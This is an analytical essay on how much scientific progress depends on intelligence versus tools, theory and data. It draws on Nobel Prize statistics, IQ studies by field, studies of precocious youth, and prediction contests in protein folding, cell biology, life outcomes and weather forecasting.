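The physicist Freeman Dyson had argued for the importance of tools long before Krauss collected his data. He thought Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had misled a generation of readers into thinking that new concepts drive all scientific revolutions. He counted about seven revolutions in the previous 500 years that began with a concept, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein, and about twenty that began with a tool. He returned to the question in *History of science. Is science mostly driven by ideas or by tools?* (2012), which contrasts Kuhn with the historian Peter Galison, who had emphasised instruments. *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) quotes Dyson as saying that both views are true but incomplete.

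Schindler classed 27 of the Nobel Prizes in physics as awards for instruments and 10 as awards for general theory, which is nearly the same ratio as Dyson's. The match is probably a coincidence, since Dyson counted revolutions over five centuries and chose them himself, but both counts suggest that tools have led to major advances more often than theory has.

Dyson also wrote that revolutions driven by new concepts explain old things in new ways, whereas those driven by new tools reveal new things that somebody then has to explain. A superintelligence could start on the first kind of work immediately, using existing data, but for the second it would have to build a tool and make observations with it.

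People have found few revolutionary concepts, perhaps because existing data rarely supports one, or perhaps because it often does and almost nobody can see it. In the second case, greater intelligence would help a great deal, and a superintelligence might find many more. We can't tell which explanation is right from the historical record, because it contains only the revolutions that people managed to start.

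### Theory had its best years in physics around 1930

The balance between theory and data also changes within a field. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) recorded when 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine did their prize-winning research, and whether it had an important theoretical component. In physics, the share of prize-winning research with such a component peaked at 46% in 1933, soon after the development of quantum mechanics, and then declined.

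Physicists in the 1920s had decades of precise measurements of the light that atoms emit and no satisfactory theory to explain them. Extra intelligence would probably have helped physics more then than it would now, when data is the scarcer input. A ranking of fields by how much they would gain from intelligence could therefore go out of date, especially if a new instrument produced many unexplained results.

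On average, theorists were 4.4 years younger than other laureates when they did their prize-winning work. But age varied much more over time than between fields. The average age of physics laureates at the time of their work rose from 37 before 1905 to 50 after 1985. Laureates also finished their training later. Early in the 20th century, most had their highest degree by age 25. By the end of the century, almost none in physics or chemistry did.

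One explanation is that people now have more to learn before they can contribute. If so, part of what slows science is the time people spend studying, which would barely slow a superintelligence. Jones and Weinberg found that these trends go together, but they don't claim to know the cause. Knowing more isn't always an advantage. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, and two years later he produced one of the first versions of quantum mechanics.

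### How far each field can trust its results

A superintelligence learning from existing data would also need to know how reliable the data is. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, tested the old idea that sciences form a hierarchy, with physical sciences at the top, social sciences at the bottom and biology in between. According to this idea, data and theory settle most questions near the top, and researchers further down have more freedom to find what they expect.

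Daniele Fanelli examined 2,434 papers from 20 disciplines, all of which described testing a hypothesis, and found that 84% reported support for it. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. After he adjusted for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times as high in psychology as in space science.

Predictable results carry less information: at most 0.42 bits on average for a yes/no result that is positive 91.5% of the time, against 0.88 bits for one that is positive 70.2% of the time. (A paper usually reports much more than yes or no, such as the size of an effect.)

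The hierarchy fits the results only loosely. Physics and chemistry had a higher share of positive results than general social science, and applied fields had high shares throughout the hierarchy. Fanelli's categories explained at most about 5% of the variation, and he judged the papers himself, knowing which field each came from. Publishing habits may matter nearly as much as subject matter. According to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, Fanelli later found that the share of positive results rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. That increase is most of the size of the gap between space science and psychology.

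A high share of positive results may mean that psychologists test ideas they already have good reason to believe, or that they leave their failures unpublished. The results deserve much more trust in the first case, but it is often impossible to tell the two apart from the published papers alone. A superintelligence could estimate how many failures are missing from statistical patterns in the published results, and reanalyse the raw data where researchers had kept it. Where they hadn't, somebody would have to run the studies again.

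## Intellectual ability and achievement in different fields

We can't tell from the history of discoveries whether greater ability would have helped scientists more in one field than in another. We might learn more by comparing scientists with one another. If the most able people achieve far more than their colleagues in mathematics but only slightly more in ecology, mathematics probably depends more on cognitive capacity. Psychologists have a century of test scores, but most of their studies address related questions instead of this one.

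### Test scores by discipline

IQ tests are scaled so that the average score is 100 and about two thirds of people score within 15 points of it. In the 1960s, John Gibson and Phyllis Light gave such a test to male scientists under 35 at the University of Cambridge. *Intelligence and Religious and Political Differences* (Dutton and Lynn, 2014) compares the Cambridge results with American figures converted from other tests. The paper uses the comparison in a contested argument about why some academics are more religious than others, but the figures are useful independently of that argument.

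| Field | Cambridge academics, 1960s | People awarded US doctorates in 1958 | US undergraduates, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 130.0 | 128 | 130 |
| Physics | 127.7 | 130 | 133 |
| Social sciences | 121.8 | 124 | 115 |

Cambridge's chemists and biochemists also averaged 130.0, its medical researchers 127.0 and its biologists 126.1. Most of these gaps are tiny, and physics and mathematics swap places between columns. Rawles, Richards and Stephens noted in letters to *Times Higher Education* that the Cambridge "social scientists" were just ten men from one faculty. Scores on the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, give a similar picture. In *IQ in different academic fields* (2013), a post on telescoper.blog, an astrophysicist lists physics at 130.0, mathematics at 129.0 and computer science at 128.5, but warns that the conversion to IQ may be questionable.

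A high average may reflect how a field selects people rather than how much ability the work needs. A department with ten good applicants for each place will have higher scores than one with two, even if the work is equally hard. *Biological Aspects of a High Socio-Economic Group* (Gibson, 1970), a follow-up on the Cambridge scientists, found an average IQ of 128.4 among those with a Cambridge degree and 124.6 among those with a degree from elsewhere. Both groups held posts in the same university's science departments, yet the gap between them was more than twice the gap between physicists and biologists. Gibson suggested that Cambridge's admissions might give more weight to the abilities that IQ tests measure.

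Classics is another field where average ability may not show how much the work needs intelligence. Discover's *Classicists are smart* reports that graduate applicants in classics are very bright, but that probably has more to do with who enjoys learning ancient Greek than with how much faster classical scholarship would advance if its scholars were cleverer.

The most suggestive comparison may be within physics. Dutton and Lynn also report the psychologist Anne Roe's tests of 64 eminent American scientists, published in 1953. Theoretical physicists averaged 168 on the verbal test and 149 on the spatial one, compared with 154 and 141 for experimental physicists. This fits the idea that theory demands more reasoning than experiment, but the groups were small and Roe had devised the test herself. She didn't give the physicists her mathematics test because it was too easy for them.

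### Beliefs about brilliance

In a 2015 study, Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues asked academics in 30 disciplines what their own field requires, including whether being a top scholar takes "a special aptitude that just can't be taught". Philosophers and mathematicians were among the most likely to agree, and molecular biologists among the least. The study was mainly about gender, and it found that fields that put more weight on brilliance awarded a smaller share of their doctorates to women. Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn replied that these beliefs no longer predicted women's share once they allowed for each field's GRE mathematics scores. Leslie and Cimpian stood by their conclusion.

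The ranking is evidence of what people in each field believe. Neither side measured whether brilliant people achieve more in philosophy than in molecular biology. Academics may know something about this from experience, but they may also be repeating what their teachers told them or flattering themselves.

### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded, compares people's early ability with what they later achieved. Since the 1970s it has used the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for 17- and 18-year-olds, to test children of 12 or 13. Clever children get nearly everything right on tests for their own age, so those tests can't separate the very able from the extremely able. According to Benbow (2009), the top 1% runs from an IQ of about 137 to over 200, which is more than a third of the whole IQ range.

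Lubinski and Benbow, who lead the study, divided more than 2,300 participants in the top 1% into four equal groups by SAT score (*Intellectual Precocity*, 2021). More than 25 years after the test, the top group was well ahead of the bottom group in doctorates, scientific publications, literary publications, patents and high incomes. *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts* (Lubinski and Kell, 2018) reports that the top group's odds were between 2.3 and 5.0 times the bottom group's, depending on the outcome. Five times the odds would turn a 5% chance into about 21%. Even the bottom group did much better than the general population, in which fewer than 2% of people earn a doctorate and about 1% earn a patent.

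To test whether high scorers achieved more only because they were better educated, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, compared 1,586 participants with others whose highest degree was at the same level. Among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. High scores might also have helped participants get into better universities, so the researchers separated the 240 who had attended one of the top 15 US graduate schools from 766 who had gone elsewhere. They found the same pattern in both groups.

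This is strong evidence that ability keeps mattering at very high levels, though the result may not be due to ability alone. A 13-year-old who does well on an exam for 17-year-olds may also like mathematics a great deal, or have parents who encourage it, and either could lead to a patent.

*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports that the level of people's ability predicts how much they achieve, while the pattern of their abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. In a group of 563 participants, mathematical and verbal test scores at 13 explained 10.5% of the variation in which category people's creative work by age 48 fell into: the humanities and social sciences, biology and medicine, the other sciences and engineering, or patents. Adding spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating shapes, raised this to 18%. But only 160 of the 563 had produced such work, 35 of them in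 biology or medicine. These groups are probably too small to show where ability matters most, for example whether an extra 100 points on the SAT brings more success in mathematics than in biology.

Results for even rarer scores are mixed. Of 320 participants in the top 1 in 10,000, 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university, compared with 4.3% of a similar group from Duke University's talent search. In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014), the figure was 4.1% for 1,650 participants in the top 1% in mathematics. These participants had been adults for more than a decade longer when surveyed, which gave them more time to get tenure, so the rarer group's true advantage is probably larger than the difference between these percentages.

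*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 with about 585 students at leading US graduate schools in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s the two groups were about equally successful. This could mean that a single childhood exam identified promising people as well as admissions committees did a decade later, or that scoring higher than a typical elite graduate student adds little. It's hard to choose between these interpretations because most future scientists get close to full marks on ordinary entrance exams, so nobody knows how far apart the two groups were in ability.

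### Do the benefits of ability diminish?

Kording and Marinescu cite studies of individuals in support of their saturation model. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following children with IQs above about 140. Many did fairly well, but far from all became eminent, and Terman remarked that "intellect and achievement are far from perfectly correlated". He also tested and rejected two boys who later won Nobel Prizes in physics, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez.

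The two rejections are weak evidence because Nobel laureates are so rare that a study of some 1,500 children would be lucky to include even one, however much ability mattered. The 2020 paper by Russell Warne and colleagues, which Kording and Marinescu cite for the story, attributes the absence of laureates to this rarity and Terman's high cutoff. Terman's later data has the opposite problem. According to the Templeton Foundation's *Gifts that keep on giving*, he wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects. The letters would have made high IQs look more useful than they were.

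Kording and Marinescu's other example is a 2023 study which found that, among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise. The study shows who earns the most but doesn't measure what ability adds, because the most able people may prefer physics to banking. In the precocious-youth study, the highest scorers were also the most likely to have incomes in the top 5%.

Scientific output is far more unequal than test scores. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka noticed that the number of authors who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper there is about one with ten. In the Duke group, 9% had at least one patent, and one person had 43.

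Shockley suggested an explanation in 1957. Writing a paper takes about eight abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. If these multiply together, someone who is 50% better at each will be about 26 times as productive (1.5⁸). Small advantages then have large effects, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model of research, where the stages also multiply.

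But most of Shockley's eight things aren't intelligence, and someone who was 50% better at only one of them would be 50% more productive. Luck matters too. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues modelled the citations to each paper as luck multiplied by a number that stayed the same throughout the scientist's career. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. The fixed number differs a lot between scientists, but it could reflect reputation and a well-funded laboratory as well as ability. So although a few people produce much of the important work, we can't tell from their output how much of that comes from being cleverer.

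### How selection hides the effect of ability

Gibson and Light concluded that "IQ seems not to be related to success as a scientist" above a threshold that varies by discipline (quoted in Rawles). The Cambridge scientists they studied had IQs from 110 to 141, and about a quarter of people score at least 110. Fifteen per cent of the scientists scored below 118, the usual pass mark for the exam that decided which English children went to academic secondary schools, and some had failed that exam.

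A varying threshold would be a valuable clue about which fields need the most ability. Unfortunately a study like this would struggle to detect the effect of ability even if there were no threshold, because its subjects are too alike. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If ability and success have a correlation of r in the whole population, and the spread of ability in the group studied is a fraction u of the normal spread, the correlation in the group falls to

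r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The formula assumes that the group was selected on ability alone and that the relationship is a straight line. The Cambridge scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 instead of the usual 15, so u, the ratio of the two, is 0.42. A correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.24, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in a discipline with 20 scientists.

Studying only successful people can also make ability look less important than it is. Suppose achievement is the total of two dice, one for ability and one for everything else. In the whole population, each extra point of ability adds one point of achievement on average. Among people with a total of 10 or more, those with an ability of 4 all have exactly 10, those with 5 average 10.5 and those with 6 average 11, so ability seems to be worth half as much. The most able people in this group also average lower on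 the second die, because people with less ability needed a higher second roll to get in.

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and chess players, and found that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people. Among the very best adults, those who reached the highest peak had tended to do less well when young. The usual criticism is that this pattern may be an effect of selection. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raises that possibility and observes that short players seem to do pretty well in the NBA, though few would conclude from this that height is useless in basketball.

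In a post that bubbles.town carried, Alex Dimakis makes the same objection and adds that the review neglects base rates. He seems right about base rates. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But even if every one of those children had become a top earner, the groups would be 80% different, because the group of earners is five times as large.

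The selection objection is less decisive. If people entered the elite purely on adult performance, selection would weaken the link with early performance but wouldn't normally reverse it. Selection could reverse it only if early success itself helped people get in, which is plausible where child stars keep their coaches and funding. In any case, early performance partly reflects early practice, so the review can't show how much ability matters.

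### Why human differences may not extend to a superintelligence

These studies record which individuals get ahead, so even a perfect one would not measure the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much faster a whole field moves when intelligence increases. Universities have a limited number of tenured posts, so an abler candidate who gets one displaces someone else, and making every candidate abler would not create more posts. Patents are partly similar, since a rival might have filed the same idea a year later. Studies of individuals can therefore overstate the return, but they can also understate it, because a discovery often helps thousands of other researchers and none of that benefit appears in the discoverer's own career.

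IQ is also the wrong kind of scale for extrapolation. It measures how rare a performance is among people, with about 2% scoring above 130. A score of 140 doesn't mean twice as much thinking as a score of 70, and there is no sensible score for a machine that outperforms everybody. So a finding about how much ten more points raise someone's chance of getting a patent can't be used to forecast what a mind a thousand times faster would achieve.

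All the people in these studies also have the same basic kind of brain. The Cambridge scientists who scored 110 and 141 both thought with neurons of about the same speed, could hold only a few things in mind at once, and had perhaps 40 working years in which to read a small part of the literature. Differences between them might look minor beside the difference between any human and a system without these limits. Somebody who studied only chimpanzees might have found that the cleverest ones cracked slightly more nuts, and would hardly have predicted agriculture from that. (Language and culture probably explain much of the human advantage, but those depend on what brains can do.)

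Finally, because people can't be copied, the studies only show what very able people achieve when they are rare and work among less able colleagues. A million copies of the best living biologist might soon have to wait to use microscopes, in which case each would achieve much less than the original. Copies of the best mathematician wouldn't need microscopes, but they might all have the same blind spots.

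## Prediction contests that compare data with method

Prediction contests help measure how much better thinking adds. Scientists' careers can't show this, because scientists also differ in equipment, funding and luck. In a contest, the organisers give every team the same data, hide some of the answers and score each team's predictions against them. Because the data are the same, the gap between the best entry and a simple one shows how much ingenuity adds. To see how much data adds, researchers can train one method on different amounts of data.

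The simple entry in a prediction contest is important because a complicated model that can't beat it hasn't improved the predictions, however much data went into the model. In weather forecasting, the simple entry might be the prediction that tomorrow will be like today.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is easy to find out, but the shape is hard to determine. Kohli (2026) writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that working out a single protein's shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that an average protein could in principle fold in about 10^300 ways (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool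 for Science*).

Since 1994, researchers have tested ways of predicting protein shapes in CASP, a contest held every two years. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have measured but not yet published, and teams predict the shapes without seeing the measurements.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest. According to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*, it produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 targets that had no related protein of known structure to copy from. But Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, says it wasn't accurate enough to be scientifically useful. AlphaFold 2, a complete redesign, reached that accuracy in 2020. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a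 metre), compared with 2.8 for the next-best team.

All the teams could learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures that had grown only modestly since 2018. So most of the improvement must have come from the method, though DeepMind also had more computing power than a university team.

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) then ran the opposite test in *OpenFold*, rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and retraining it on random samples of the archive. They measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted distances between neighbouring parts of the protein match the real ones.

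| Protein chains used in training | Share of the full set | Accuracy after a short training run |
|---|---|---|
| about 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | over 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 |

The first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 at the 2018 contest, so the better design, with 1,000 structures, roughly matched an older one that had far more. The exact number is unclear, because Ahdritz and colleagues report over 100,000 chains, while the antibody review gives 29,427 structures after the removal of close relatives. The two versions also faced different test proteins. Even so, this is one of the clearest measurements of how much data a better idea can replace, with the older design using roughly 30 to 100 times as much data as the newer one.

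This result has limitations. Every version of OpenFold also received a comparison of each protein with related sequences from enormous databases. These comparisons hold clues about shape, because amino acids that touch tend to mutate together. The short runs also missed some of the rarer structural features. And DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2's design by testing ideas on the full archive, so someone starting from scratch with 1,000 structures might never have found it.

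Hassabis describes the roughly 150,000 known protein structures as "just about enough data". At $100,000 each, they would have cost $15 billion. The OpenFold results suggest that training on a tenth of them would have achieved most of the accuracy, but only for someone who already knew which model to build.

Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a model on about 6,400 chains from only 10% of the known fold types, and it did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. Models could still generalise surprisingly far. Proteins are built largely from spirals and flat sheets, and a model that had seen almost no sheets scored above 0.7 on proteins containing both.

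AlphaFold 2 used theory as well as data. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* attributes part of the system's accuracy to knowledge that the designers built in. For example, they designed the network to reflect the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, so it didn't have to learn this from data. The last stage of training also penalises structures that break known rules of chemistry, such as those with two atoms in the same place.

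But AlphaFold 2 doesn't seem to contain a theory of how proteins fold. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* tested whether the steps such programs take to reach a structure reveal anything about how real proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 was right 61% of the time on what amounts to a yes/no question. Some proteins can switch between two quite different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained on data with no alternative shapes. It got 57% of the alternatives right, mostly those involving small or moderate changes, but systematically failed on proteins that switch folds. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used the same retrained version and traced some of the original's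 successes to structures in its training data.

General-purpose AI now allows a more direct comparison, because the reasoner can stay the same while only the data changes. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave 12 AI agents proteins from the 2024 CASP contest and let them write code, but not use specialised neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.9 out of 100 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. The agents came near the score of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's later version, when they had a close relative of the protein to copy from, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when they didn't.

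Even the 24.1 may depend a lot on data. Tu (2026) found in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* that the latest Claude models can predict the next amino acid in obscure bacterial proteins that have no papers about them, an ability the models could hardly have learned from textbooks. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models mostly remember protein shapes instead of working them out. A superintelligence might be better at deriving shapes from physics, but so far very capable reasoners have needed the archive too.

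Researchers mostly treat structure prediction as solved for single proteins with many known relatives. The open-source program ESMFold2 has greatly expanded AlphaFold's set of 200 million predictions (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). The contest has moved on to harder problems, such as how several proteins fit together. In November 2026, a Chinese team took several first places at the 17th CASP in Rome with a system that runs several prediction programs and picks the best result, according to the news agency Xinhua (毛 and 杨, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*).

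### Cells and their genes

Biologists would like a similar program for cells, one that predicts how turning one gene up or down changes the activity of all the others. It would save many experiments. Several groups have built large neural networks for this, some trained on measurements of millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven of these models. Their first test used leukaemia cells in which experimenters had boosted 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and predicted the effects of boosting the other 62 pairs. The baseline added the two single effects. If boosting gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and boosting gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that boosting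 both will raise it by 3.

Every model had larger errors than this sum. In 5,035 of a possible 124,000 cases, two genes together did something that their separate effects didn't suggest. These surprises are arguably the interesting cases, and the models were no better at finding them than a rule that assumed nothing in the cell ever changed.

In the second test the models had to predict the effects of genes that nobody had altered in the training data. One baseline was the average effect of all the genes in that data. The other was a linear model that describes each measured gene by a list of ten numbers, g, and each altered gene by another ten, p. It predicts the measured gene's activity as

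b + gᵀWp,

where b is the gene's average activity and W is a ten-by-ten table of weights fitted to the data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got their most useful result by changing the source of the linear model's numbers. Numbers from networks trained on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than random ones. Numbers from experiments that altered genes in a different type of cell gave the best predictions. Data from a much smaller set of altered cells therefore improved predictions more than data from the undisturbed cells, which fits the difference between observation and intervention.

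All four of their datasets came from cancer cells or other laboratory cell lines, but other groups found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, reported that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods, and *Systema* found that averages performed about as well as leading models on ten datasets. The scoring is part of the problem. Many genetic changes disturb a cell in similar ways, so a model can score well by predicting the typical disturbance without predicting the effects specific to a particular gene. Large models do better on some other measures, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled.

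The 2025 result is somewhat out of date. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026) introduced a model that recovers 49% of the achievable signal in 32 tests, compared with 33% for a simple average and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The team changed the method by making the model focus on how each response differs from the average. They also used a lot of data, first 564 million cell profiles and then experiments with 15,905 different interventions. It's hard to tell from the headline figures whether the method or the data contributed more.

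Contest results from November 2026 suggest that data matters more than method. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, won the Arc Institute's second Virtual Cell Challenge and credited its own Billion Cell Atlas. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. Because the teams weren't working from the same data, the contest is a poor test of methods, but the leading teams' decision to put their effort into experiments is some evidence that data matters.

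They probably still have far too little data. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes 200 million possible pairs, and the experiment on leukaemia cells covered 124 of them.

### How children's lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge, sociologists asked teams to predict six outcomes for families in a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The outcomes, measured when the child was 15, included school grades, eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job. The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, though many entries were blank. The organisers also gave them the outcomes for half the families to learn from. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues describe the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020).

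The 160 teams used methods from ordinary regression to the machine learning of the day. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for always being right. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A baseline with four variables did almost as well. Three of them described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

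The errors also depended much more on the family than on the method. Nearly every team got the same children wrong, those who did far better or worse than expected. So ingenuity added very little in this contest, unlike in CASP.

It's tempting to conclude that lives are unpredictable, but a low score has several possible causes. Let y be the outcome, x the data the teams have, z everything that anyone could have measured beforehand (including x), and f(x) a team's prediction. The expected squared error is then the sum of three parts:

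E[Var(y|z)] + E[Var(E[y|z] | x)] + E[(E[y|x] − f(x))²].

The first part of the prediction error is unpredictability that would remain even if researchers had measured everything. The second comes from things they could have measured but didn't. The third is the gap between the team's prediction and the best possible one from the same data. Better thinking about the existing data, or data on more families, can reduce only the third part.

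A contest score doesn't show how much of a team's error comes from its method, from missing data or from luck. Suppose a grade is y = ab + c + e, where a, b, c and e are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The teams know a and b, interviews could have revealed c, and e is luck. A team that looks at one variable at a time will explain none of the variation in grades, because neither a nor b predicts the grade alone. A team that tries combinations will explain a third of it, and could explain two thirds if it also knew c. The first team can't tell from its score that a better method was available, and the second can't tell whether interviews would improve its predictions.

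Other evidence can narrow this down. When 160 teams with different methods make the same mistakes, weak methods become a less likely explanation, though the teams may all have missed the same thing. Researchers can also check whether accuracy is still rising with more examples. For proteins, accuracy had nearly levelled off at 10,000 structures. The Fragile Families teams had about six variables for every family they could learn from, which makes learning hard for any method, so more families might well have helped.

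Repeating an experiment is better still. If two identical dishes of cells respond differently, we shouldn't expect any model to predict either response perfectly, and the size of the difference shows how close a model could get. Researchers can't repeat a childhood, so for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues used the next best method and interviewed 40 of the families in depth. They conclude that we should expect many such outcomes to stay unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

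They may be right, but the contest tested methods from before 2020 on a few thousand families. Germans Savcisens and colleagues had records of health, jobs, income and addresses for about six million Danes, roughly 1,400 times as many people. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2024), they predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years more accurately than the existing methods they compared. Predicting death is different from predicting school grades, so this result can't settle how much of the Fragile Families error came from missing data, but it suggests that 0.05 is a poor guide to the final limit on prediction.

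### Weather forecasts

Weather differs from the other three problems because scientists already know the main equations. Forecasters have traditionally solved them step by step on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's GraphCast does not solve these equations and instead learns from 39 years of past weather. In *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues compared it with the leading physics-based forecast on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast lead time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

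Learned models have since become routine. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose forecast GraphCast beat, has run its own learned model alongside its physics model since February 2025. Chaos still limits how far ahead either kind of model can predict the weather.

GraphCast is weaker evidence that data can replace theory than it appears, because physics equations helped produce most of the data it trained on. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured at any given moment. To fill the gaps, the European Centre runs a physics model forward a few hours, corrects it against the available measurements, and repeats the process through decades of records. GraphCast learned from the result, though it doesn't contain the equations itself. To predict tomorrow's weather, it also needs an estimate of today's that is made with the help of a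 physics model.

Mihai Alexe and colleagues at the European Centre left out the physics and trained a model only on raw observations. The model, described in *GraphDOP* (2024), made useful forecasts up to five days ahead. This suggests that physics helps a lot here but isn't necessary. GraphDOP also has a different design, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the physics.

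Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues ran a test more like OpenFold's. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), they retrained a weather model after removing the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from its training data. Its everyday forecasts were as good as before, but it couldn't accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some success, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Physics models have less of this problem because their equations apply to storms of any strength, even if no such storm has been recorded.

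### Is theory still necessary?

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that very large datasets were making the scientific method obsolete. He wrote, "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." Google could match advertisements to web pages without any theory of either, and he thought science could work the same way, with correlation replacing causal models.

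Google Flu Trends soon became the critics' favourite example. It estimated flu cases in the United States from people's Google searches. David Lazer and colleagues showed in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Its makers had searched 50 million terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points. If each irrelevant term had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting well, about 50 would have done so by luck. Searches about high-school basketball matched the flu season, and excluding them required knowing that basketball doesn't cause flu.

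The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a different objection in *The End of Theory in Science?* (2009). He thinks science is about explaining patterns, not only finding them. On this view, even if AlphaFold 2 predicted every protein's shape correctly, how proteins fold would still be an open question. Anderson could reply that a drug designer who needs a protein's shape doesn't much care how it folds.

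AlphaFold and GraphCast support Anderson's argument better than anything available in 2008. Both make predictions that scientists rely on, without an explicit theory of the process they predict. But theory produced much of GraphCast's training data and shaped AlphaFold's design, and both kinds of model struggle with cases unlike their training data. The results for cells count most heavily against Anderson, because correlations in millions of undisturbed cells helped very little. The Fragile Families Challenge is weaker evidence either way, since he could fairly say that 4,242 families is not "enough data".

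How much theory a problem needs probably depends on how well the data covers the cases people care about. For example, forecasters can get by with very little theory if they have measurements of every kind of storm, but they need the equations of physics if their data doesn't include the strongest storms.

### Hassabis's three conditions

Hassabis looks for three things when he decides whether a problem suits today's AI. The problem should involve searching an enormous number of possible combinations. It should have a clear objective to maximise or minimise, like the score in a game. And it should have enough data to learn from or a simulator that can generate more, ideally both.

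| Problem | Vast search space | Clear objective | Enough data or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cell responses | Yes | Disputed | Not yet |
| Life outcomes | Not obviously | Yes | Probably not |
| Weather, days ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes, both |

The conditions match the results quite well, although Hassabis described them after AlphaFold had succeeded. They leave out whether the target is predictable at all. A weather forecast for a particular day next year has the same search space, objective and data as a forecast for this Thursday, but it can't be made accurately. Hassabis suspects that most natural systems are learnable, because whatever has survived for a long time must have some stable structure. That seems plausible for proteins, which evolution has selected for folding reliably, but less so for a family's chances of eviction.

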